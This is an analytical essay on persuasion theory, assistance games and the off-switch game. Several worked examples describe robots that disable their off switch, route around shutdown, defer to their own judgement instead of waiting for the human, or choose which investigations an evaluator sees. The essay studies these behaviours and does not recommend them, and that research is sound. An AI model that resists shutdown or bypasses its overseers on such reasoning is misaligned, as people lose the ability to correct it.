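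To be safe, the new prosecutor should act as if the rate of guilt were 20 per cent and implicate every guilty defendant and a quarter of innocent ones. This is the more truthful investigation from our example. It guarantees him a conviction rate of at least 40 per cent, and the conviction rate rises if more defendants are guilty.

In this two-state problem, learning the true rate wouldn't raise the result he can guarantee, because the lowest plausible rate is the worst one for him in every respect. Rosenthal proves that with two verdicts and more than two states, no single prior is worst in this way. A persuader who knows the true prior can then guarantee more than one who doesn't, whatever that prior is. He may not need to know the whole prior. It is enough, for instance, to learn the probability of each state in which the other person would want to refuse him.

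A persuader whose estimate is slightly wrong can also fail completely if he ignores the possibility of error. If the judge requires 51 per cent certainty instead of 50, she will never convict on the original investigation. But a prosecutor who allows for this can get her to convict with probability 0.3 / 0.51 = 0.588, barely less than the original 0.6. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) shows that small uncertainty about the other person's preferences almost always has a similarly small effect, whether the persuader plans for the worst case or minimises regret.

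Their exceptions depend on exact ties. In one, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. She values a long-term contract at 1, a short-term one at 0.1 and rejection at 0. If the recruiter is indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified candidate, she can reveal whether she is qualified and get an expected payoff of 0.5. If he likes the long-term contract even slightly less, he never offers it, and her expected payoff must be below 0.1.

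### Why he has to commit himself

The prosecutor succeeds because he chooses the investigation before he knows the result and has to report whatever he finds. If he could see the evidence privately and say anything he liked, he would always say "guilty", so the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives a persuader more than commitment does, so a less trustworthy prosecutor can't do better than 0.6 either.

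They argue that commitment is often realistic. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the accused, and leading medical journals consider clinical trials only if researchers registered them before enrolling patients. Sometimes the audience watches the test, as when a drinks company runs a public tasting. Partial commitment allows the same outcomes as full commitment if the prosecutor can hide results but can't forge them, and the judge knows which investigation he ran.

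The prosecutor may not need to be reliably honest. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a central bank that sometimes issues an official report by its announced method and sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader chooses. A firm reading the report can't tell which has happened. In the courtroom, suppose the judge gets an honest report with probability h, and otherwise the prosecutor simply claims that the defendant is guilty. She will still convict if innocent defendants are implicated no more than three times in seven overall. He can arrange this, and get his 0.6 probability of conviction, whenever h is at least 4/7. If h is 0.8, his honest investigations can implicate only 29 per cent of innocent defendants, because his false claims account for the rest of the three in seven. If h falls below 4/7, she stops believing him and acquits everyone.

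In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026), a persuader runs tests in private and shows only the results he likes. He can't fake a result, but the other person doesn't know how many tests he was able to run. For example, a company's product might be equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer will adopt it only if she is at least 75 per cent sure it is good. With full commitment, the company would run a single test that a good product always passes and a bad one passes a third of the time, so she would adopt the product two-thirds of the time.

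Suppose the company can't commit and, after each test, has an even chance of being able to run another. It can choose a stricter test, which a bad product passes only one time in five, repeat it as often as possible and show the buyer a pass if it gets one. A bad product then gets at least one pass a third of the time. The buyer allows for the tests she hasn't seen, reaches the same 75 per cent and adopts the product just as often as before. Arieli and Stewart prove that the persuader can match the full-commitment payoff whenever he can always run at least one test and the other person has a response bad enough for him to deter deviation. Such a response always exists if he cares only about her decision.

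In the setting of *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, the shared record would itself provide the commitment that persuasion needs. An agent with its own aims could therefore persuade the evaluator as the prosecutor does, by choosing which investigations to carry out in front of her.

A fuller record does limit persuaders in some repeated settings. In *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs*, Iyer, Xu and Zu (2023) consider a platform that advises a long series of people whose choices affect what happens next, such as drivers deciding where to look for passengers. The long-run payoff the platform can achieve is highest when these people know nothing about past states and actions and lowest when they know everything. If they learn the history after a delay, a longer delay increases that payoff.

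### Learning about the evaluator

The prosecutor needs to know how strong the evidence must be for a judge to convict, but not why she is hard to convince. A judge who initially thinks guilt is 20 per cent likely and requires 50 per cent certainty to convict will give the same verdict on any evidence as one who starts at 30 per cent and requires 63 per cent. The first is more sceptical about the facts, but the second cares more about protecting the innocent. Cohen's agent does have to tell the two apart, because it tries to maximise the evaluator's own utility.

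Both agents have reason to experiment on their evaluator. Suppose the prosecutor thinks our two judges are equally likely and will bring a series of cases before the same one, who considers each case separately. If he tries the looser investigation in the first case, he expects a conviction with probability 0.3 instead of 0.475. But there is a 60 per cent chance that the report implicates the defendant, and he will then learn from the verdict which judge he faces. Knowing this would raise his average chance of conviction in later cases from 0.475 to 0.5375. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if at least five cases remain after the first.

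If the prosecutor learns that the judge starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt, he will go back to the looser investigation. Her share of correct verdicts will then fall from 82.5 to 70 per cent, and an innocent defendant's chance of conviction will rise from 25 to 43 per cent. His uncertainty protected her, but he had an incentive to resolve it. Cohen's agent, by contrast, uses what it learns about its evaluator's values to bring about what she wants, and it loses its main reason to manipulate what she sees.

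Learning about her beliefs is less reassuring, even with Cohen's agent. An agent that still had a lot to learn about her values could, like the office robot with its scanner, use better knowledge of her prior to mislead her.

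## Would the evaluator report its values truthfully?

The evaluator may also have a reason to mislead the agent. *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* assumes that she reports the utility of what she thinks has happened, whatever the agent then does. One reader objected that the agent does what is best given its own beliefs about the state, which may not be best given hers. If she chose rewards strategically, she would pick those that made the agent do what she thinks best, even if they misrepresented her values or prior. Cohen agreed that this seemed correct. Economists have noticed the same problem. *Slow persuasion* (2019) points out that different priors typically create a conflict of interest between two people with the same objectives.

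### Exaggerating to get the right action

In an example of our own, a robot can take a risky action that is worth +1 to the evaluator in state G and −1 in state B. Doing nothing is worth 0. The evaluator gives G a probability of 0.8 and the robot gives it 0.3, although they have seen the same evidence. For simplicity, she tells the robot directly what success and failure are worth to her.

If she tells the truth, the robot expects 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 from the action and does nothing. She expects 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 from it, so she thinks the robot is making a mistake. If she claims instead that success is worth x, the robot expects 0.3x − 0.7, which is positive when x is above about 2.33, so a claim of 3 would make it act. Claiming +10 for success and −10 for failure wouldn't, because the robot's choice depends only on the relative sizes of the two values.

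A larger lie would remove the disagreement altogether. Her odds on G are 4 to 1 and the robot's are 3 to 7, so hers are about 9.33 times as high. If she claims that success is worth 9.33, then whatever further evidence they both see, the robot will choose as she would, because that evidence multiplies both their odds by the same factor.

She could also misreport her prior if the robot treats her opinion as evidence about the state. Suppose the robot thinks evaluators are three times as likely to be confident of G when G is true as when it is false. Learning that she is confident would raise its probability of G from 0.3 to 0.56, and it would act. An evaluator who gave G a probability of only 0.6 would still want the action, so she would have a reason to sound more confident than she was.

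### When the agent expects exaggeration

Suppose the robot knows that failure costs her 1 but thinks that success could be worth anything from 0 to 4, with every value equally likely. By the robot's estimate, acting is worthwhile if the value is above 2.33. By hers, it is worthwhile if the value is above 0.25, where her expected gain (0.8 × 0.25) equals her expected loss (0.2). If the robot believed whatever it was told, every evaluator with a value above 0.25 would claim at least 2.34.

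A robot that foresees this learns from such a claim only that the value is between 0.25 and 4. The average value in that range is 2.125, so the action is worth 0.3 × 2.125 − 0.7 ≈ −0.06 and the robot does nothing. No other claim would get the robot to act either, because every evaluator who wanted the action would make it.

This also harms evaluators who agree with the robot about what to do. If success really is worth 4, the robot would expect 0.5 from acting, but the evaluator can't show that she isn't exaggerating. If she could commit to honesty before learning what the task was worth to her, as the prosecutor commits to an investigation, she would expect 0.97 instead of 0.

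If the possible values ran up to 5, the average after a high claim would be 2.625, and the robot would act whenever she asked it to. But her report would amount to a yes or a no. If the robot later had to weigh this task against another, it wouldn't know whether success was worth 0.3 or 5.

### When is honesty the better policy?

Cohen didn't think the incentive to misreport was a big problem. He thought a human evaluator would be wise to report her utility honestly, "rather than assume they know something the AI doesn't". In our example, he is right if the robot's probability is closer to the truth than hers. If G is the true state in 30 per cent of such cases, exaggerating lowers her utility by 0.4 on average. If it is the true state in 80 per cent, she misses an average gain of 0.6 by reporting honestly.

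She doesn't know the true frequency, so she has to consider what she can infer from the robot's disagreement. Since her odds on G are 4 to 1, she should change her mind about the action only if she thinks the robot is at least four times as likely to assign G such a low probability when the state is B as when it is G. She could reasonably think so if the robot's prior summarised thousands of similar cases, but not if its designers had picked the number arbitrarily.

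Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, discuss the condition that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent with the same values only if she "totally trusts" it. She totally trusts the agent if, whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least t, she also expects that quantity to be at least t. They prove that when values may differ as well, delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating a particular kind of decision can require much less alignment.

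One of their examples shows that a person can have good reason to let an agent make a decision without having good reason to be completely honest with it. A person gives rain a probability of 0.5. The agent gives it either 0.6 or 0.4, and she is sure that it will rain if the agent says 0.6 and stay dry if it says 0.4. The agent is well informed but underconfident. For any x, she should let it decide whether to take a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains, because it will never do worse than she would.

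But suppose the bet costs 0.9, so she gains 0.1 if it rains and loses 0.9 if it doesn't. If she reports honestly, the agent refuses the bet even when it gives rain a probability of 0.6. By our calculation, if she claims winning is worth 1, the agent will take the bet when its probability of rain is 0.6 and refuse when it is 0.4. She then expects to gain 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 instead of nothing. Honesty is her best policy for every bet only if she also agrees with the agent's probabilities once she learns them.

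Cohen's assumptions make his advice harder to apply. He assumes that the agent and the evaluator see the same record, so the agent can know more than she does only through its prior. But her prior also contains knowledge from before the task, and the agent's prior may lack some of it. An evaluator who has watched this kind of action succeed for years knows something the agent doesn't. She would still do better to show the agent her records than to lie about her values, if it can take them into account.

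Exaggeration can also backfire on an evaluator who is right about G. If the robot believes that success is worth 3, it may use that figure in later tasks. Suppose a later task has the same payoffs, but she and the robot both give success a probability of 0.3. The robot will go ahead, and she will expect to lose 0.4. By her own estimate, she is still 0.2 better off after one such task than if she had been honest, but 0.2 worse off after two.

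### Delegating to someone with a different prior

The disagreement matters less if the agent can investigate before acting. Suppose our robot can find out whether the state is G, but doing so lowers utility by 0.1. If the evaluator reports her values truthfully, the robot expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from checking first, so it checks. The evaluator expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from this plan, more than the 0.6 she expected from acting at once, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

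A principal (someone who delegates a decision) may even prefer an agent who disagrees with her. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies. The right policy is worth 1 to both of them and the wrong one 0. The minister can learn which is right, but only he bears the cost. If he thinks his favourite policy is right with probability μ, he will investigate only if the cost is below 1 − μ.

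Suppose the president is 80 per cent sure of one policy and learning costs the minister 0.3. If the minister shares her opinion, he won't investigate, and her expected payoff is 0.8. If he is only 60 per cent sure, he will investigate, which raises her expected payoff to 1. In this simple version, the most uncertain minister is always at least as good for her as any other. In Ilinov and colleagues' full model, the minister can also choose what kind of evidence to gather, and his prior biases that choice. The best minister for her is then one who leans the same way as she does, but less strongly.

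They also show that the president could do just as well by appointing a minister with suitably different preferences instead of different beliefs. Our evaluator relies on a similar equivalence when she changes the robot's idea of her values because she can't change its beliefs.

If the true state becomes known after each decision, the two sides may not need to rely on their priors for long. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, study this case for a principal and an agent who face a long series of decisions, without assuming anything about how the states arise. The principal forecasts the next state from past ones and chooses a policy that still works if the agent responds slightly less than optimally. If the agent has no private information and uses what it knows consistently, then under some further conditions the principal eventually does almost as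 well as with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Cohen's evaluator may never learn the true state, so she can't count on experience to resolve the disagreement.

### Can both sides be doing their best?

Cohen also doubted that a general assistance game has a Nash equilibrium, in which the agent and the evaluator each do the best they can given the other's actual policy. But in a finite assistance game with a shared prior, the optimal pair of policies is always a Nash equilibrium.

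When the priors differ, the two sides may disagree about which pair is best, but a finite game still has an equilibrium. Suppose there are finitely many steps, actions, observations and rewards, and finitely many combinations of prior and utility function that the evaluator might have. We can treat each combination as a separate player. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any game with finitely many players and strategies, as long as the players can randomise. The theorem holds for any payoffs, so it still applies when the players calculate their expected payoffs from different priors. *Bayesian games with nested information* (2024) credits Harsanyi with the proof for games with finitely many types and actions.

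As in games with a shared prior, the equilibrium may be useless, with the evaluator making claims at random and the robot ignoring them.

Infinite games are more difficult. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2025) proves that equilibria exist in a wide class of games without a common prior if the players' beliefs meet a condition. There must be a single probability distribution that makes the players' types independent and gives zero probability only to events that every player also gives zero probability. This always holds if the types can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It can fail if two players see the same number drawn from a continuous range, because each is then certain of the other's number and no distribution can give every possible number a positive probability. The paper also mentions a game that has no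 equilibrium, with finitely many actions but a very large set of types.

Cohen's universal setting isn't too large in this sense, because the computable priors, the computable utility functions and the states of W can all be numbered. An equilibrium should therefore exist if the horizon and the lists of actions, observations and rewards are finite and all the utility functions share a bound. The obstacle is computing it. If the agent predicts a strategic evaluator by simulating her reasoning, and she reasons by simulating the agent, neither simulation will finish.

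Each side also needs a prior that gives some probability to the other's best strategy. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. It is hard because a player who considers every computable opponent is usually not computable, so an opponent who considers only computable players would rule that player out. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves it with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program could ask which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. In that case, the oracle answers at random, which makes the two outputs equally likely.

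Wyeth and colleagues prove that mutually optimal strategies exist for any computable multiplayer game, and that a program with access to the oracle can compute them. An ordinary computer can only approximate the oracle, just as it can only approximate the probabilities of Cohen's agent. The theorem assumes that all players have the same description of the game. Its proof derives each player's best response separately, so it could probably allow players to have different computable priors, though Wyeth and colleagues don't show this.

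*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), an earlier version of this work, shows that a player who has to learn the game while playing it may play badly if it simply maximises expected utility. Players can avoid this by Thompson sampling, in which they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and act for a while as if it were true. Players who do this converge to an approximate equilibrium.

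Cohen's doubt therefore seems too strong. But his agent isn't looking for an equilibrium, because it assumes its evaluator follows a fixed rule. If she reports strategically, the agent is wrong about her policy.

### Learners that expect to be taught

People may also act strategically to help a learner, like the human who made one paperclip and one staple to show a robot that she valued them almost equally. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether a robot should expect this. A "literal" human simply pursues her objective, and a literal robot assumes she does. A "pedagogic" human chooses actions that teach a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is teaching.

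In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is literal, lowers its probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, lowers it to zero, and may be completely wrong if she wasn't.

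Milli and Dragan prove that when the human and the robot share a payoff, mistaking a literal human for a pedagogic one is always at least as bad as mistaking a pedagogic human for a literal one. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, because she adapts to that robot. A literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot's policy is the best response to her.

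The robots were tested on data from 60 people who moved around a grid containing three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Literal participants earned points only for their own moves, while pedagogic participants also earned the points scored by a learner who watched them. The robots had to work out which of eight possible reward functions applied. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with pedagogic ones. But the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot even with pedagogic participants, though not by a statistically significant amount.

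One reason may be that people don't teach consistently. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in those simulations. Giving it a model that predicted people's moves better didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting behaviour from objectives but worse at inferring objectives from behaviour.

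Cohen's agent is literal in this sense, because it takes every reward as an honest report. Making it suspicious would protect it from exaggeration, but it could then misread an honest evaluator. If success really is worth 4 and she says so, our suspicious robot still assumes an average of 2.125 and turns down an action that both of them would want.

Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't show which mistake is worse here, because it requires both sides to judge the results the same way. When success is worth 1, the evaluator expects 0.6 from exaggerating to a trusting robot and 0 from being honest with a suspicious one. By the robot's probabilities, exaggerating to a trusting robot is worth −0.4, so the suspicious robot does better.

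## Does the uncertainty keep the agent cautious and open to correction?

An agent that misreads its evaluator will do less harm if it moves carefully and lets her stop it. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, posted under the name michaelcohen, Cohen argues that uncertainty about what she wants makes an agent careful only while the agent expects to learn more. Cohen thus questions the first of two natural expectations about an uncertain agent, that it will be careful and that it will let her stop it.

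### Uncertain but not careful

In an example of our own, a robot can take an action worth either +10 or −8 to its evaluator, with equal probability. Refraining is worth 0. If the robot will never receive evidence about which value is correct, acting has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = +1, so it acts. It would do the same if it knew the action was worth +1. Cohen points out that an agent that expects to learn nothing behaves as if its utility function were the probability-weighted average of the candidates.

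Now suppose the robot can ask her first and she will answer truthfully. It asks, because it will then act only if the action is worth +10, which gives an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The robot is as uncertain as before, but now it can expect an answer.

Cohen measures what the agent expects to learn by its expected information gain. If w(u) is the agent's present probability for a utility function u, and w′(u) is its probability some steps later, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

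Σ w′(u) × log₂( w′(u) / w(u) )

The sum runs over all the candidates and is zero if no probability has changed. The agent doesn't yet know its later probabilities, so it averages the sum over the evidence it might receive. In our example, a truthful answer moves one candidate from 0.5 to 1 and the other to 0, so the expected gain is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the robot can't ask, the expected gain is 0.

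An agent may have no reason to wait for an answer even if it expects to learn something from it. If her answers were right only 55 per cent of the time, then after a "no" the robot would still expect 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 8 = +0.1 from acting. It would gain nothing by asking, because it would act whatever she said. Her answers can change what the robot does only if they are right more than five times in nine.

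### How long the learning lasts

Cohen added that the expected gain from whatever the agent is already doing "goes to 0 pretty fast", and cited a theorem. Rohin Shah objected that the theorem covers only the limit, not how fast the gain approaches it. Cohen agreed, but said he believed the expected gains over all time steps have a finite sum with probability 1. He thought this would make the gain at step t shrink faster than 1/t.

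The limit arises because an agent that starts with a finite amount of uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this reasoning for an agent that is uncertain about its environment and is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn by exploring. The paper proves that the agent's probability of exploring tends to zero. The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about utility functions. Our robot starts with one bit of uncertainty, so it can't expect to gain more than one bit in total, however long it runs. On average, there can be at most ten steps from which it expects to gain more than a tenth of a bit.

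This supports Cohen's belief about the total, but a finite total doesn't guarantee that the expected gain shrinks as fast as he suggested. Suppose an agent expects to gain 1/k² bits at step 2ᵏ, for each k, and nothing in between. The total is about 1.6 bits, but at step 1,024 the agent expects to gain 0.01 bits, about ten times 1/t.

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) prove a bound on how quickly their agent's exploration declines. The agent hands control to a human mentor whenever it explores, and it explores more often when it expects to learn more about the world and the mentor. The squares of its exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum, which they say essentially means that the probability in episode i shrinks faster than 1/√i. This is a weaker guarantee than 1/t. The theorem concerns what the agent learns about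 the world and its mentor's behaviour, and nobody has yet proved Cohen's rate for learning about utility functions.

Running out of things to learn is harmless if the agent has learned what matters. But in the example with states G and B, an agent whose evaluator never saw the state stayed at even odds about her values forever. That agent would keep taking the action worth +1 on average under those odds, even if its evaluator lost 8 every time.

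### The off-switch game

A careful agent might still refuse to let anyone stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but is unsure how much a particular action is worth to her. It has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
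- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The human knows the action's value, U, and, being rational, allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of the larger of U and 0. With our numbers, that is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as asking first. Acting at once is worth 1, so the robot's incentive to wait is the difference, 4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is never negative if the human is rational, and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem about free information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. The robot would not accept a switch that lightning might trip, because if lightning switched it off half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.5.

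The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The last column of this table, which we calculated for our example, assumes that the human makes the wrong decision equally often whether the action is good or bad:

| Robot's probability that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which it won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 44% |
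| 0.90 | 8.20 | 9.00 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.8% |

A robot that is certain of U will defer only to a human who never makes a mistake that matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

They also analyse a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

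σ² × (average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because her decisions depend on U. This gain grows with the robot's uncertainty, but designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

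*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the robot first learns from the human's stated preferences. If she sometimes errs, it will stay under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility function rather than making a single best guess. The paper also shows how a sensible person can appear unreliable. Someone forced to choose between two options she can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the robot will count this as error.

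### A human who is wrong about the state

The human in the off-switch game knows what the action is worth, but an evaluator with a mistaken prior may not. In another example of ours, the evaluator and the robot both know that the action is worth +10 in state G and −8 in state B, but the robot gives G a probability of 0.9 and she gives it 0.3. She expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6 from the action, so she would switch the robot off if it waited for her. The robot expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2 from acting and 0 from waiting, so it bypasses her.

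Being unsure of her prior doesn't make this robot any more willing to wait. If her prior would lead her to allow the action with probability p, waiting is worth 8.2p, which is never more than 8.2. Uncertainty about her utility function does give the robot a reason to defer, but uncertainty about her prior gives it one only if it treats her opinion as evidence about the state.

If the robot can show her the state first, the conflict disappears. She will then allow the action in G and stop it in B, as the robot would, so the robot loses nothing by waiting. Any remaining doubt about her values would make it prefer to wait.

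### When the robot has ruled out the truth

The off-switch theorem also requires the robot's uncertainty to include the human's real values. Suppose the action is really worth −8 to the human, but the robot thinks it is worth either +10 or +2, with both equally likely. The robot expects 6 from acting and can't do better by waiting, because it thinks the human would switch it off only by mistake. If it thinks there is any chance of such a mistake, it will disable the switch.

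Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much damage a small programming error can do. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which and advises the robot accordingly. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and values the bad outcome at +54. That robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because both possible outcomes look better to it than the safe action. In 5 per cent of games, a robot with the error takes the risky action when it is harmful. These games lower the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other games can make up.

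Carey then gives the human an off switch to use after the robot has taken the first step towards the risky outcome. The faulty robot ignores it. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can advise the safe action and switch off any robot that does otherwise, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the switch if it can find a route around it.

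Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably help. If the reward is large, working robots shut down too and nobody gains anything. If it equals what the robot would have expected from continuing, the faulty robot accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the switch when doing so would leave it slightly better off.

Carey says that an error in the prior would cause the same problems, and that the examples would need only a trivial change to show it. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even when the rest of the system is wrong. Cohen's theoretical agent avoids this particular failure because it gives some probability to every computable utility function, but any buildable version would have to leave most of them out.

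A human can also lose control of a robot that gives her real goal some probability. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* has an example in which a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. They have stacked two blocks, and she moves next. If she wants the first shape, her block has to go at the side. If she wants the second, the side and the top are equally good. A robot that assumes she is simply building the shape she wants will double its odds on the first shape when she puts a block at the side. If it started with a probability of 0.25 for the first shape, its odds rise from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a probability of only 0.4, so it completes the second shape. Putting the block on top would make the robot certain that she wants the second shape. So if she wants the first shape and the robot starts with a probability above two-thirds for the second, neither move can stop it from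 building the second.

A robot that expects her to signal on purpose would do better. It would reason that someone who wanted the second shape would have put her block on top to remove all doubt, so a block at the side must mean the first. The paper proves that in a special class of games, this kind of reasoning reveals the human's goal in one step, whatever the robot believed at first. Milli and Dragan's experiments suggested that such robots misread people who aren't trying to teach. In response, the paper argues that these robots react more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control.

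### Learning first and deferring never

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision at the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such a source among the conditions for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

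Our first example shows how this can happen. If the human makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 5 − 0.9 = 4.1. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch and learn exactly what she wants by reading her old letters, but doing so would lower utility by 0.5. That plan is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so the robot prefers it.

The article *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), it is a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, where the off-switch game originated. Suppose (the numbers are again our own) that a human wants one of three jobs done, and the robot thinks each is equally likely to be the one she wants. The robot would achieve 10 by doing the right job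 and nothing by doing the wrong one. If she switches it off, she will do the job herself and achieve 6.

A robot that has to decide today expects only 3.3 from guessing, so it lets her switch it off. But if it can watch her for a while before choosing, it expects nearly 10 from the start, so it stays on and has a reason to resist being switched off even while it is still uncertain.

The article considers making the robot believe that it can't learn the human's values by watching her. This would remove the robot's reason to defer, because her reaching for the switch would no longer be evidence of what she wants. If her behaviour is uninformative because it does fairly well under every candidate utility function, a more capable robot could probably find something that does even better under all of them. The robot averages over any doubt it can't resolve, as in Cohen's argument.

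The article tentatively suggests an agent that believes its conclusions about value will be wrong however it reasons. It compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the wrong one.

Shah didn't find the objection compelling. He replied to michaelcohen that if designers could give an agent the right candidates and the right way to interpret evidence, it would be fine for the agent to maximise expected utility and prevent people from shutting it down. The agent would be "aligned but not corrigible", meaning it would do what people want without letting them correct it. In our example, she is better off with the robot's 10 than with her own 6. Shah worried instead that designers couldn't meet those two conditions.

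Ivan Vendrov made a similar defence in *Updated Deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment* (2022). He noted that the article's robot assigns zero probability to the human's true utility function. If it assigned some, a robot that refused to be switched off would either be right that refusing was best for the human or have mistaken beliefs, which are a danger for almost any design. Vendrov conceded that competition might favour systems that are good at acting over systems that form accurate beliefs.

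The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that many researchers want correctable systems because they expect to get the prior wrong. Uncertainty can't protect them from that mistake once the agent has updated on all the evidence. Another commenter asked why anyone with a prior good enough to learn human values would put it into a powerful agent, when they could first use it to learn those values and inspect the result.

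Christiano's point still holds despite Vendrov's defence. People hardly need the off switch unless the robot's prior is wrong, and in that case the robot may disable it. But Christiano also allowed that the robot might be far from having complete evidence. Until then, a robot that still has much to learn from people has a reason to listen to them.

### When the assistant knows something she doesn't

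Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an assistant may avoid shutdown even if its prior is right and the human is perfectly rational. In their version, the assistant and the human share a payoff and a prior, but each receives a separate observation of the state. The assistant then acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the human decides.

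In one example, the human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its waiting. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2, so the average payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She then knows that any code it asks about is modern, so she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant bypasses her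 in half of all cases, and the code fails in half of those.

Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the assistant's observation contains no information about the state beyond what the human's observation contains. If instead the human's observation adds nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to wait. Cohen's agent sees nothing that its evaluator doesn't, so the first result would apply to it if the two shared a prior.

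Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the example, there are three versions of the system and two types of code, all equally likely:

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, it should run type A without asking and wait only for type B. This gives an average of 1.33, while always waiting would give 1.17 by our calculation. Knowing the type of code helps her more when she can see the whole number, and the assistant can tell her the type only by running type A without asking, so that she knows any code it does ask about is type B. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

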